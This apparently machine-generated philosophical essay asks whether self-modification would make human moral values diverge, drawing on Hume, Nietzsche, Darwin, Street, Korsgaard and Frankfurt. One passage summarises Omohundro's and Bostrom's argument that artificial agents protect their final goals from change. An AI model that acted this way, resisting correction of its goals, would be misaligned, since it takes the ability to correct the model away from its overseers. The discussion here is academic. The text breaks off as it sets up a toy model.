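# Would Human Moral Values Diverge Under Self-Modification?

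## What does it mean for values to diverge under self-modification?

The divergence of moral values under self-modification is a problem in ethics and in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. It concerns what would happen to moral agreement if people could rewrite their own motives. Suppose Ruth and Owen agree on nearly every moral question they could be asked today. They agree, for example, that cruelty is wrong, that promises bind, and that the rich owe something to the poor. Each then gains the power to edit their own motives. Ruth has always thought her jealousy ugly, so she deletes it. Owen finds guilt exhausting and turns his down by half. Each can then make as many further edits as they like.

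Two people's values diverge if they end up further apart than they began. A change they share doesn't count as divergence. If both remove their capacity for boredom and become content to spend their lives watching a wall, their values have changed a lot, and probably for the worse, but are no further apart than before.

### Values, drives, and how people change them

A value here means something a person cares about for its own sake and would still endorse after thinking about it. Ruth's concern for her children's happiness is one. A drive is a standing source of motivation, whether or not the person endorses it. Owen's wish for status gets him to work early and makes him talk too much at dinner, and he would rather be without it. (Plenty of drives do have their owner's approval. Most people are glad of their compassion.)

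Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own motives or mental capacities by acting on the brain or, in thought experiments, by editing the mind directly. Someone who takes a pill to feel less anger is modifying herself. Reflection means changing one's values through learning, argument and imagination, without intervening on the brain. For example, someone might read about slaughterhouses, think about it for a month, and stop eating meat. Both may have the same aim, but an argument has to persuade a person through motives she already has, while a pill can change someone whom no argument would have moved.

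Either route can alter a value in several ways. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes replacing a value, adding one and refining one. Anna, who used to eat meat, replaces a value when she changes her view of animals' moral standing. Bob adds one when he acquires compassion and keeps his courage. Clara, who once took honesty to mean never knowingly saying false things, refines that value when she decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Refinement is an easily overlooked source of divergence. Clara could instead have decided that honesty permits white lies, so two people who both sincerely value honesty could disagree about what to tell a friend with a bad haircut.

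Some apparent changes in a person's values leave what she ultimately values unchanged. Philosophers distinguish what is valuable "for its own sake" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*) from what is valuable only as a means to something else. In Ammann's example, a person wants a yellow box nearby because she believes it holds chocolates, and she loses interest when she learns it's empty. She still cares about chocolate as she did before. Garry, who sets out to learn to love poetry and succeeds, is a harder case. He may have gained a new value, or he may have found a new source of the pleasure he was already after. The difference hardly matters for most readers of poetry, but it matters a lot for someone who can modify himself. If Garry only wanted pleasure, he has no reason to keep his love of poetry once he can make himself take the same pleasure in something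 that requires less effort.

Ruth and Owen's agreement could be of the yellow-box kind. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the far future would agree about what is good, compares hedonists, who think only pleasure is good for its own sake, with people who think a good life means getting what you want. Both camps favour good health, though neither thinks health is good in itself. Once each camp can build exactly the life it recommends, the two lives start to look very different.

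### Beliefs, motives and outcomes

If, after their edits, Ruth believes eating animals is wrong and Owen doesn't, their moral beliefs have diverged. If they both still believe they ought to give a tenth of their income to the poor, but Owen, with half his guilt gone, no longer gets round to it, then only their motivations have diverged.

The outcomes people want can conflict even when their motives are exactly alike. Egoism is the view that a person has ultimate reason to promote only his or her own good. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers two thorough egoists, Bob and Sally, who each want good things for themselves. They share the same kind of value, but they will fight over the last seat in a lifeboat. A value that refers to the person who holds it, as theirs does, is called agent-relative.

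The philosopher Thomas Nagel found a formal way to pick such values out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains with two principles. In both, p stands for any person and A for any act:

- There is a reason for p to do A if A would make somebody happy.
- There is a reason for p to do A if A would make p's friend happy.

In the principle about friends, p appears in the "if" clause, so what counts as a reason depends on who p is. Replacing "p's friend" with "p" gives roughly egoism. Derek Parfit, who coined the terms, distinguished agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same aims, from agent-relative theories, which give different people different aims.

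If self-modification turned everyone into an egoist, people would have the same kind of values, but everyone's wishes for the world would conflict. This might not be visible from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) points out that egoists often do well to cooperate, since each of them needs other people to get goods like defence and friendship, and nobody trusts a person who breaks promises whenever it benefits them. (That reason lapses when the other party is too weak to help or retaliate.) Peaceful behaviour is therefore fairly poor evidence that people want the same things.

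### The argument for divergence

The case for expecting Ruth and Owen to part ways has four steps:

1. A person's moral commitments are a balance among drives, such as compassion, fear, a sense of fairness and the wish for status.
2. The balance is contingent: it could have settled somewhere else.
3. Self-modification can shift it.
4. Nothing pulls the shifted balances back together.

The conclusion follows only if people would make different edits. If everyone took the same pill, their values might all change in the same way. But Ruth and Owen chose different first edits simply because their temperaments differed, and it would be surprising if billions of people all chose alike. Depending on which drives they favoured, people might become hedonists, egoists, negative utilitarians (who put reducing suffering before everything else) or something that has no name yet.

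Anyone who rejects the idea of a balance needs an alternative, and one candidate is psychological egoism, the claim that each person has a single ultimate aim, her own welfare. The evidence is mostly against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a series of experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues on why people who feel strong empathy help others. If they help to end their own distress, they should help less when they can easily escape it. If they help because they fear what others will think, they should help less when they can do so in secret. Neither prediction held. The subjects may have expected their distress to continue after they left the room, but one self-interested explanation after another did badly. Even if psychological egoism were true, it would offer little reassurance about divergence, because the outcomes people want would already conflict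 before anyone modified themselves.

Another alternative to the balance is that human values have a hidden unity. *Broad Picture of Human Values*, an online essay, describes two intuitions, one that human values are an unstable mess of contradictory heuristics, and the other that each person is approximately pursuing one specific scale of preference that stays the same across lifetimes and cultures. If the stable scale is real, editing one of Ruth's drives might change how she pursues her ends without changing the ends. A follower of Kant would instead say that moral commitments come from reason, and that the drives only help or get in the way.

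In *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Fabiano (2018) appeals to evolutionary history to defend the claim that human values are contingent. If our ancestors' small groups had been more isolated, Fabiano argues, people today would be more inclined to think it permissible to ignore suffering far away. Someone who denies contingency would have to hold that any creatures much like us would have settled near the same balance of kindness and self-regard, perhaps because groups can't survive without a certain mixture of the two. That view has some plausibility, but it threatens the argument for divergence only if the same pressure continues after people start to modify themselves.

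Doubts about the technology weaken the argument less than one might expect. The philosopher John Harris, whom Fabiano quotes, is sceptical that any intervention could affect people's aversion to the wicked without also affecting their aversion to the good. But an imprecise drug would still change the balance of a person's drives, just not in the way they chose. To block the argument, one would have to show either that drugs and implants don't alter drives, which is hard to reconcile with their existing effects, or that people would decline to use them.

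The argument for divergence depends mostly on the claim that nothing pulls people's values back together. Anyone who denies this has to name something that does, such as a moral truth, a common human nature, social pressure or the need to survive. Sandberg and Fabiano, in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, simulated a version of the last of these. Their agents play games with one another, and each can change how it weighs its own and other agents' payoffs to maximise its own satisfaction. Agents with very low payoffs drop out of the population. On that assumption, the model has a broadly stable "prosocial attractor", a cooperative state toward which the population tends. Because this pull in the model depends on removing agents with very low payoffs, a society rich enough to keep everybody alive however they behave might not have it.

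There is also a reason to expect self-modification to push values away from where they started. Fabiano describes Steve, who considers all violence wrong but still thinks life on Earth is worthwhile. Steve takes a pill to become less aggressive, which makes him mind violence more, so he takes another. Eventually he thinks no number of happy lives could outweigh the violence in the world, and he favours human extinction. He would never have taken a pill with that effect at the start, but he now has no wish to go back, because each edit also made undoing it less appealing. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, another online essay, gives a less extreme example. It is hard to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. A person who drops one of these beliefs has a much easier time, and is unlikely ever to take it up again.

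Steve's case is oversimplified, since only one of his values is strengthened and he apparently has no friends to dissuade him. But the mechanism is plausible, and someone who began with a pill that strengthened their indignation at injustice could move far in the other direction.

### Would a moral truth settle it?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or thinks. (Some philosophers use the word more loosely, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true.) Anti-realism denies this, and the encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into three positions. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments express something more like disapproval than a belief that could be true or false. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are meant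 to be true but never are, which is how an atheist thinks of claims about God. Non-objectivists hold that there are moral facts but that they depend on us, as a diamond's price does and its being made of carbon doesn't.

It's tempting to suppose that realism would bring people together and anti-realism would let them scatter. Neither follows.

If moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, everyone could be wrong about them. Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" gives a reason to worry that we are. If evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help us survive and reproduce, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to match an independent moral truth. Realists can reply that the match is no coincidence if cooperation and social bonds are what is valuable. They can also reply that evolution presumably shaped our capacity for abstract mathematics too, and nobody doubts mathematics for that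 reason. Even if the realists are right and people find the moral truth, they still have to care about it. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. Internalists think moral belief always brings some motivation, but then, as Forethought observes, people who suspect the truth is demanding may prefer not to learn it. Someone who had already learned it could modify themselves to weaken the motivation and, if the internalists are right, lose the belief too.

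Anti-realism allows for plenty of moral agreement. People agree on the price of a diamond although the price isn't a physical property of the stone, and people with similar brains and upbringings might agree about cruelty in much the same way. But anti-realism removes a reason to expect agreement among people who started out different or have made themselves different. On the anti-realist picture that Carlsmith examines, only the demand for coherence and a person's contingent starting point guide reflection, and many sets of values are coherent. Self-modification changes the starting point for all later reflection.

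There are many positions between the two labels. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, the online writer Wei Dai begins with the possibility that there are facts about what everyone should value, and that most intelligent beings discover them and come to share preferences. In a later alternative, reflection leads people to different values, and where someone ends up can depend on whether she had a cup of coffee before she started. One of the intermediate possibilities fits Ruth and Owen fairly well. Moral facts exist, and part of each person's mind can find them and be moved by them, but that part doesn't fully control what the person does. Such people would share some moral values and differ on others. Their values could still diverge where the moral facts left room for difference, even though realism would be true.

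### How far self-modification could reach

Studies of the hormone oxytocin suggest that it increases altruism and cooperation, but also favouritism toward one's own group. Fabiano discusses these studies as early evidence that biomedical moral enhancement might be possible. Electrodes can do more than drugs. Fabiano cites a 1986 clinical report that patients who control an electrode, implanted for medical reasons, that stimulates brain regions associated with pleasure use it compulsively and lose interest in everything else. Neither is much like Ruth and Owen's ability to pick out a single drive and set its strength.

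Implants or genetic changes that could adjust one motive in an adult and leave the others alone are still speculative. Mind uploading, the hypothetical running of a human mind on a computer, is further off. It appears as a future technology in one scenario in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, and Forethought imagines people who upload and then modify themselves into any of a million different forms. Suber's *The Ethics of Deep Self-Modification*, which is about machine minds, emphasizes that a mind made of code can edit itself exactly, and so may judge some deep changes worth a risk that would deter a human. The same would presumably be true of an uploaded person. Someone like Ruth, who would never let a surgeon treat her jealousy with a probe, might be willing to delete the code that produces it, assuming such code exists and she knows what else it does.

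## Do moral commitments rest on competing drives?

Deleting Ruth's jealousy will change her morals only if they partly depend on it. A premise of the argument for divergence is that a person's moral commitments are a balance among their drives, so Ruth's would depend partly on her jealousy. If the commitments come from something else, such as reason, she could edit her drives as much as she liked and still believe that promises are binding.

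### Reason and the passions

David Hume made the classic argument that moral commitments rest on drives. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reason can't oppose passion because it can't motivate anyone by itself. He was rejecting a view, often held by earlier philosophers, of moral life as a fight between the two that reason ought to win. People use reasoning to work out how ideas relate, as in mathematics, or what causes what. A merchant adds up what he owes someone because he wants to pay the debt. If he cared about nothing that the sum could help him do, knowing it wouldn't move him to act.

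Hume concludes that only an impulse can hold back another impulse. Suppose Owen finds a wallet, wants to keep it, and hands it in anyway. On Hume's view, another passion must have moved him to hand it in. If that passion was calm, Owen could mistake it for reason. Benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children can all move people without agitating them, and because reasoning is quiet too, people confuse the two. Hume takes strength of mind to be the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones.

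Hume adds that a passion can't be true or false. Anger, like thirst or being more than five feet tall, doesn't represent anything, so no fact can contradict it. A passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. For example, a man who longs for a fruit stops longing for it when he learns that it tastes foul. Without such a mistake, Hume thinks it is not contrary to reason even to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

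If Hume is right, better reasoning might never lead Owen back to his earlier values once he has edited himself to feel half as much guilt. If he knew exactly what the edit would do, he made no mistake, and reason can neither justify nor condemn his choice.

Hume's argument depends on a narrow account of reason, in which reason only discovers relations among ideas and causes and so can't motivate anyone. Kantians think reason can also discover what there is reason to do, so they will say Hume assumed his conclusion. His point about calm passions is harder to dismiss, because Owen can't tell by introspection whether reason or a calm benevolence made him hand in the wallet.

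### Which drive is in charge?

Hume mostly describes a conflict between two groups of passions, the calm and the violent, whereas Friedrich Nietzsche describes a conflict among many drives. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that every basic drive would gladly be master of all the others, and that a philosopher's morality reveals "in what order the deepest impulses of his nature stand to each other". He describes willing as a kind of commanding in which the same person gives the order and obeys it. The person then calls the commanding part "I", much as a ruling class takes credit for whatever its country achieves.

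In *The Dawn of Day*, Nietzsche attributes the order of a person's drives largely to luck. Drives need feeding, and daily experience feeds them without any plan. When a stranger laughs at them in the street, one man picks a quarrel, another checks his clothes, and a third is pleased to have added to the world's cheerfulness, depending on which drive most needed feeding at the time. A drive that gets nothing for months withers, so an adult's character is as accidental as the experiences that fed his drives. If Owen had grown up with a sick brother to look after, he might have more compassion today and less interest in status.

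Nietzsche's view implies that even if people could choose which drives to strengthen, other drives would determine their choice. He lists six ways to combat a strong drive, including avoiding whatever excites it, restricting it to fixed hours, indulging it until it disgusts you, and tying it to some painful thought. But he denies that the wish to combat it is up to us. When someone struggles against a craving, he says, the intellect is only "the blind instrument of another rival craving". Ruth says she deleted her jealousy because it was ugly. Nietzsche would look for the drive that made it seem ugly to her, which might be pride, or fear that her friends would leave.

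Nietzsche's evidence that moral commitments rest on competing drives is mostly his own observation of people, including himself. It is also too easy for him to suggest a drive behind whatever a person does after careful thought. Since he thinks we can't see the real contest of motives, nobody can show that he picked the wrong drive. His theory would be more convincing if it made predictions.

### A drink at five o'clock

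In *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2005) explains temptation by proposing that the value of a reward follows a hyperbola as its delay grows. The value falls steeply over the first short delay and then flattens out, so a small reward can look bigger than a large one when it is very close. Someone who on Monday prefers a large reward on Saturday to a small one on Friday may therefore prefer the small one when Friday comes. Conventional theories assume a governing faculty, something like the ego, that discounts future rewards at a constant rate. A person like that would never change her mind merely because time had passed, as most people do.

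A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* uses the example of the writer John Cheever, who makes plans in the morning that he will frustrate by drinking in the afternoon. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a drink is worth 30 to him when he has it at 5 pm, and a good evening's writing is worth 100 when he gets it at 8 pm. In a simple hyperbolic formula, a reward's present value is its full value divided by one plus the delay in hours.

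| Time | Value of the drink | Value of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 am | 30 ÷ 9 = 3.3 | 100 ÷ 12 = 8.3 |
| 4 pm | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | 100 ÷ 5 = 20 |
| 5 pm | 30 ÷ 1 = 30 | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 |

For most of the day, a man prefers writing to drinking. At about 4.43 his preference flips, and at five he drinks. By eight the pleasure is over and he wishes he hadn't. His interests in writing and drinking peak at different times, so his preference changes without his learning anything new or reasoning badly.

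Ainslie argues that the man can stay sober by treating today's choice as a prediction of his later ones. If he drinks today, he has reason to expect that he'll drink tomorrow, when the temptation will be the same. Suppose it is five o'clock on Monday and he believes that whatever he does now he will do every day until Friday. He is now choosing between five drinks and five evenings of writing. The four later drinks are far away and add only about 2.5 to the 30 for today's drink, while the four later evenings add about 7.8 to the 25 for today's writing. Writing now has the higher value, 32.8 to 32.5, so he writes. But if he can persuade himself that Monday doesn't count because it's his birthday, the choice is again between one drink and one evening, and he drinks.

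In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie describes such arrangements as self-enforcing contracts that a person makes with himself over time, which require neither a separate faculty of will nor parts of the brain with incompatible goals. Owen's habit of keeping promises might work in the same way. Any single promise can be tempting to break, but he may keep it because he thinks that if he breaks it, he won't be able to count on himself to keep the others. That would explain how a firm commitment could arise from competing interests with nobody in charge of them. It wouldn't show that moral commitments in particular arise this way, since a burglar could use the same method to make himself practise picking locks.

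Ainslie also concedes that the model can't uniquely predict a person's preferences from his earlier incentives. Two Cheevers with the same numbers could end up with different rules, one counting every weekday and the other making an exception for Mondays. This supports the argument for divergence more than anything else in the model, because the same drives can settle into different balances.

### Bees with consciences

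In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin asks why a person regrets following one natural impulse rather than another, when the impulse he followed was the stronger. He thinks social instincts such as sympathy last longer than hunger or the desire for revenge, though they aren't stronger. Hunger disappears after a meal and is then hard to remember vividly. Similarly, when a thief looks back, the desire that made him steal has faded, but he still feels sympathy and cares what others think, so he regrets the theft.

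Darwin illustrates this with the swallow, which sometimes abandons its chicks when it feels the urge to migrate. If the mother could remember as people do, she would arrive in the south, no longer feel the urge, and constantly picture her chicks dying. Darwin says that a man with little sympathy, whose bad desires still seem strong when he recalls them, would feel hardly any remorse, and that almost nothing but fear of punishment would restrain him. Someone who reduced his own sympathy far enough would be in the same position.

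Darwin believed that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as we are, but he did not think it would be the same as ours. He thought that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

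The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution to its population problem. Darwin doubted it, replying that many human societies had resorted to killing infant girls. Judging only by what Darwin proved, I think Sidgwick has the stronger argument, because what some societies did is weak evidence about what a bee would conclude after enough reflection. But Sidgwick doesn't explain where the superior bee would get its preference for mildness. Reflection could build on any sympathy the bee already has for its brothers, but if it has none, it's unclear what would first move it toward a milder solution.

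Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) presents the modern version of Darwin's argument. It lists six judgements that people in most times and places have accepted, including that they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, that a kindness deserves a kindness in return, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. Street then reverses all six, so that helping someone gives him a reason to hurt you, and altruists deserve punishment. The reversed judgements are easy to understand, but they don't predominate anywhere. Natural selection can explain this, because creatures that attacked their offspring and sought out their predators would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees provide further evidence, since they seem to feel that another chimpanzee's help calls for help in return, although they can't put it into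 words.

Street adds that the urge to care for one's young is far older than the ability to judge that one ought to. Evolution added the ability to make and question such judgements on top of existing motives. Street acknowledges that the evolutionary story is partly speculative, and presents the philosophical argument as conditional on it.

If this account is roughly right, human values are contingent in the sense that a different history of selection would have produced different ones. That isn't enough to show that they would diverge under self-modification. All living humans share most of that history, so Street's argument also explains why they start out agreeing on so much. Contingency also doesn't show that the balance between drives is easy to shift now, since traits shaped by selection, such as the human spine, can be hard to change.

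Street's argument is aimed at moral realism, and whether it succeeds is disputed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a single normative claim and argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had. Whether our motives are contingent doesn't depend on who is right. More important here, Street counts rational reflection as an influence on human values separate from selection and culture. Evolution may have supplied our drives, and we may then have used reason to do something with them that no drive could do.

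### Is endorsement one more drive?

Kantians believe that moral commitments don't rest on competing drives. Darwin quotes Immanuel Kant's praise of duty, "before whom all appetites are dumb, however secretly they rebel". A Kantian can accept that people have competing drives. But a person can step back from any drive and ask whether to act on it, and knowing which drive is strongest doesn't answer that question.

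Christine Korsgaard develops the reply in *Self-Constitution* (2009), using Plato's comparison between a soul and a city. When a city's assembly votes according to its constitution, the decision belongs to the whole city, including the citizens who voted against it. If a mob takes over the town hall, its decrees belong only to the mob. Similarly, Korsgaard thinks an action is Ruth's own when it comes from the principles by which she governs herself. If her strongest drive had simply won, the action would just be something that happened inside her. So when Ruth endorses a motive, the endorsement is an act of the whole person and not another motive competing with the rest.

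Nietzsche made nearly the same comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the part in command merely mistook itself for the whole. Korsgaard can more easily explain why Owen's disapproval of his wish for status feels so unlike simply wanting something else more, while Nietzsche can more easily explain why people's considered principles so often suit their temperaments.

Self-modification is a problem for Korsgaard's reply because the capacity to endorse depends on the brain as much as jealousy does. Brain injuries and drugs can already weaken people's control over their impulses. Suppose Ruth damages her ability to step back from her desires, and then always acts on whatever she wants most at the moment. Korsgaard can reasonably answer that Ruth has lost some of her ability to value anything, rather than gained new values, just as a city whose assembly has collapsed has lost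 its ability to make laws.

But suppose Ruth leaves that ability intact and changes what she finds acceptable when she uses it. She used to reject any plan that was unfair to strangers, and now such unfairness bothers her only slightly. She still deliberates and governs herself by principles. She chose the edit after careful thought, so it too was the act of a whole agent. The comparison with the city doesn't rule this out, because a city can amend its constitution by proper procedures, and two cities that began with the same constitution can amend theirs in opposite directions.

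Kantians need the further claim, which Kant and Korsgaard both make, that self-government itself determines what a person can endorse. On their view, anyone who acts for reasons must act on principles she could will everyone to follow, and must value humanity in other people as she does in herself. If that's correct, an edit that left Ruth an agent could at most make her worse at living up to morality, but couldn't free her from it.

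The step from universal principles to shared moral values is probably the most disputed in Kantian ethics. The demand for universal principles seems to exclude "I may break promises whenever it suits me, while everybody else keeps theirs". It's much less clear that it excludes "everyone should reduce suffering before doing anything else", or even "everyone should seek their own pleasure". Two people who each scrupulously followed one of those last two principles could want very different things. Hume would add that a concern for consistent principles may itself be a calm passion. If an edit can weaken that concern, it is as exposed to self-modification as any drive, whatever we call it. Korsgaard may well be right about what it is to act, but that would give little reason to expect edited agents to agree.

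### How different are people to begin with?

Ruth and Owen begin with similar values, and it matters how typical they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Psychological Unity of Humankind" (2008) gives an evolutionary reason to think they are typical. Complex machinery, in the mind as in the body, depends on many genes working together. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so such machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone carries the genes for it. Otherwise those genes would rarely come together in one person. People should therefore have the same basic emotions, just as they have the same organs.

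Drawing on the work of Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, Kaj Sotala replied in "The Psychological Diversity of Mankind" (2010) that evolution may have had too little time to build new mental mechanisms since humans spread across the world, but that it can change the strength of existing traits much faster. The differences between sheepdogs and terriers are an example.

These views are compatible, and the argument for divergence depends only on the second. Ruth and Owen both feel jealousy and guilt, but in different amounts. Two people could have exactly the same drives but balance them very differently, and so end up with different moral commitments.

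Knowing how much of our morality is genetic would not tell us how large the differences between people are. Street suspects that when people differ over a fully formed judgement, such as whether one ought to help those who help you, most or all of the variation comes from influences such as culture and upbringing, but thinks that the more basic tendencies underneath were heritable for much of our evolutionary history. Heritability measures the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, not the amount of variation. Genes build our eyes, yet the heritability of having two eyes is close to zero, because people who have fewer have mostly lost one through accident or disease. An attitude could also be highly heritable while hardly varying at all. Differences that come from upbringing matter just as much for divergence, since someone whose parents taught her to prize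 loyalty above everything will bring that value with her when she decides on her first edit.

Phil Goetz took the most extreme position in an essay whose title claims that human values differ as much as values can differ. He looked at the memoirs of film stars, reasoning that people with enough money and fame to do as they please reveal what humans really want. He concluded that men and women differ in which things they want for their own sake and which they want only as a means. A few celebrities are a poor sample, and what people do is an imperfect guide to what they would endorse after thinking about it, as Owen's behaviour at dinner shows. People who have thought hard about their values can also be badly wrong about them. Taken literally, the title also conflicts with what we observe. If human values differed as much as they could, we should often come across communities that punish kindness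 and reward deliberate harm, as in Street's reversed list, but we don't.

A more plausible view lies between these. In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, Scott Alexander argues that nearly everyone has at least a little instinct both to favour those close to them and to treat everybody alike. Few people who say foreigners matter as much as fellow citizens want to move most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, to clinics in Africa, where the money would go much further. Some people who say a country should look after its own have given money to foreign countries after natural disasters.

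People form moral principles after they already have competing drives. Alexander imagines two men who each care more about their wives than about strangers, and who each give a token amount to help the poor in Africa. The first treats his partiality to his wife as noise and concludes from the donation that we must help all people equally. The second treats the donation as noise and concludes from his partiality that we must put those closest to us first. They seem to have opposite moralities, although their motives are almost identical.

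Alexander's evidence is American opinion on immigration, which has swung quickly within both political camps. He says half of the liberals who now find opposition to immigration incomprehensible opposed immigration ten years earlier. He thinks they had both sets of instincts all along and switched when it became convenient. This explanation fits the facts, though a sceptic could say that views which change so easily were never values, and that people's deeper commitments might be more rigid.

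Alexander accepts that some differences are fundamental. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political and social question, but she thought it good to create extra happy people and he didn't. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times and came no closer to agreement. He also doesn't value biodiversity for its own sake, unlike some environmentalists who share his position on every issue that people actually debate. These differences don't follow party lines and almost never matter in ordinary life, so two people could easily go for years without noticing that they disagree.

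The two husbands' principles make little difference to how they live, because each still has the instincts that his principle leaves out. Alexander describes any effect the principles do have as "the tail wagging the dog". If the husbands could edit themselves, the first could remove his special concern for his wife, and the second could remove the twinge of pity that makes him donate. Each would only be aligning his motives with what he already says he believes.

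## What would people change if they could edit their own motives?

The two husbands in Scott Alexander's example could edit their motives to fit the principles they already profess. According to a well-known argument, they wouldn't want to, because almost any change to what a person values looks bad by the standards of what she values now. People with full control of their motives would therefore mostly leave their values alone. Ruth might still delete her jealousy, which she never endorsed, but she and Owen could own the editing equipment for a thousand years without their values diverging.

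### Gandhi and the murder pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows that taking it would lead him to kill. He would be happy with the pill after taking it, but that doesn't count in its favour, because he is choosing based on what he wants now.

The online writer erratio asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, for example if he were the only person who could stop a researcher from completing a dangerous AI. The answer depends on which kind of pacifism he holds now, before taking it. If he wants as few killings as possible, whoever commits them, he should take the pill whenever it would prevent more deaths than it causes. If he wants never to be a killer himself, which is an agent-relative value, he should refuse even then.

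The argument also applies to goals other than pacifism. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies it to artificial agents with any goal, such as one that loves books. If an arsonist talked that agent into wanting to burn books, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it once cared about, so it has a strong reason to guard its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this reason "goal-content integrity" and restricts it to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. Agents revise their other goals as they learn, as the person with the yellow box did after finding out it held no chocolates.

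Both writers allow exceptions. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that someone might give himself a desire for revenge, even at great cost, and then show it to his enemies so that they leave him alone. Bostrom adds that an agent might make promise-keeping a final goal so that others will trust it, or might already have a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming the sort of agent that compassion moves. In each of these cases the agent's existing goals favour the change. (The case of promises is mildly encouraging. If people could inspect one another's motives, many who started out with different values would have the same reason to make themselves trustworthy.)

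Having many drives doesn't by itself exempt people from the argument, even though Gandhi, in the story, has only one goal. Omohundro considers a robot that wants to play both chess and checkers. It has to weigh one game against the other, but once it has settled the weights, it has as much reason to protect them as a pure chess player has to protect its desire to play chess. An agent with fifty goals and fixed weights between them would refuse Gandhi's pill as firmly as Gandhi does.

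The relative weight people give their goals changes over time. The man in the previous section preferred writing at nine in the morning, but by five he preferred drinking. If he could edit his motives at nine, he would remove his desire to drink. At five he might remove the part of his conscience that keeps him from enjoying it. Each edit would protect what he wanted most at the time, so following the rule "protect your goals" would lead him to make opposite edits on the same day.

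Omohundro expects agents to remove conflicts like this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, and anyone who notices can take her money. So perhaps Owen would first make himself consistent and then protect the result. But he could become consistent in many ways, and his choice could depend on the time of day he made it. By protecting his new goals, he would then preserve any differences from Ruth that the edit had created. Owen may also have less reason to become consistent than Omohundro supposes. Bostrom points out that people with incoherent beliefs lose little by them if they don't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and the same seems true of incoherent wants.

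### Which part of the person holds the pen?

If no single goal determines which motives people would change, something else must. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do something from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have a certain desire. His example is an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him. Frankfurt thought that such an addict takes sides in this conflict, and that he acts against his own will when the craving moves him to take the drug. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it.

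Frankfurt's distinction suggests that people would remove the motives they want not to have and strengthen the ones they wish were stronger. The addict would delete his craving, and a wanton would have no reason to use the device. But it is unclear why second-order desires should have this authority, since, as the philosopher Gary Watson objected, they are simply more desires. If Ruth can ask whether she approves of her jealousy, she can also ask whether she approves of her disapproval, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself decisively to one side, which makes the further questions pointless. That may describe how it feels to make up one's mind, but it doesn't explain why Ruth and Owen would decide the same way. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, runs into the same difficulty when it includes greater self-control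 among the improvements that would show what a person really wants. It concedes that this raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which others.

*Valence & Normativity*, by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), gives a more psychological account. Byrnes thinks the brain assigns each thought a positive or negative value, which he calls its valence, and that people tend to act on the thoughts with positive valence. When a smoker who is trying to quit thinks about how a cigarette tastes, the thought is attractive and she smokes. She doesn't smoke if she instead pictures herself from outside, as someone who has failed to quit, because that thought is unpleasant.

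Byrnes also explains why the values people profess are so much nicer than their behaviour. When people say "I care about my family", they think about how the listener will take it, which makes their self-image prominent, while the tedious work of caring for a family comes later. People can be entirely sincere and still profess values that have little influence on what they do.

Editing one's own motives is probably more like making a resolution than like lighting a cigarette on impulse. If so, people would tend to delete motives they'd be embarrassed to admit to and strengthen those their friends admire. This would make friends' values more alike, but not necessarily everyone's. Byrnes mentions a mafioso who takes pride in his immorality and judges what to be proud of by other criminals' standards. If he could edit his motives, he might well remove his last traces of mercy. And if people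 carried the editing device around with them, they would also use it at times like five o'clock in the afternoon, when they care less about their self-image.

### Ann and Ben

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how much can depend on the way people choose their edits. It is not a theory of how minds work. Ann has three drives, with weights of 0.40 for pleasure, 0.35 for her own survival, and 0.25 for compassion. Ben has the same drives, but his weights for pleasure and survival are swapped. In each round of editing, both raise every weight to some power k, then rescale the weights to add up to one.

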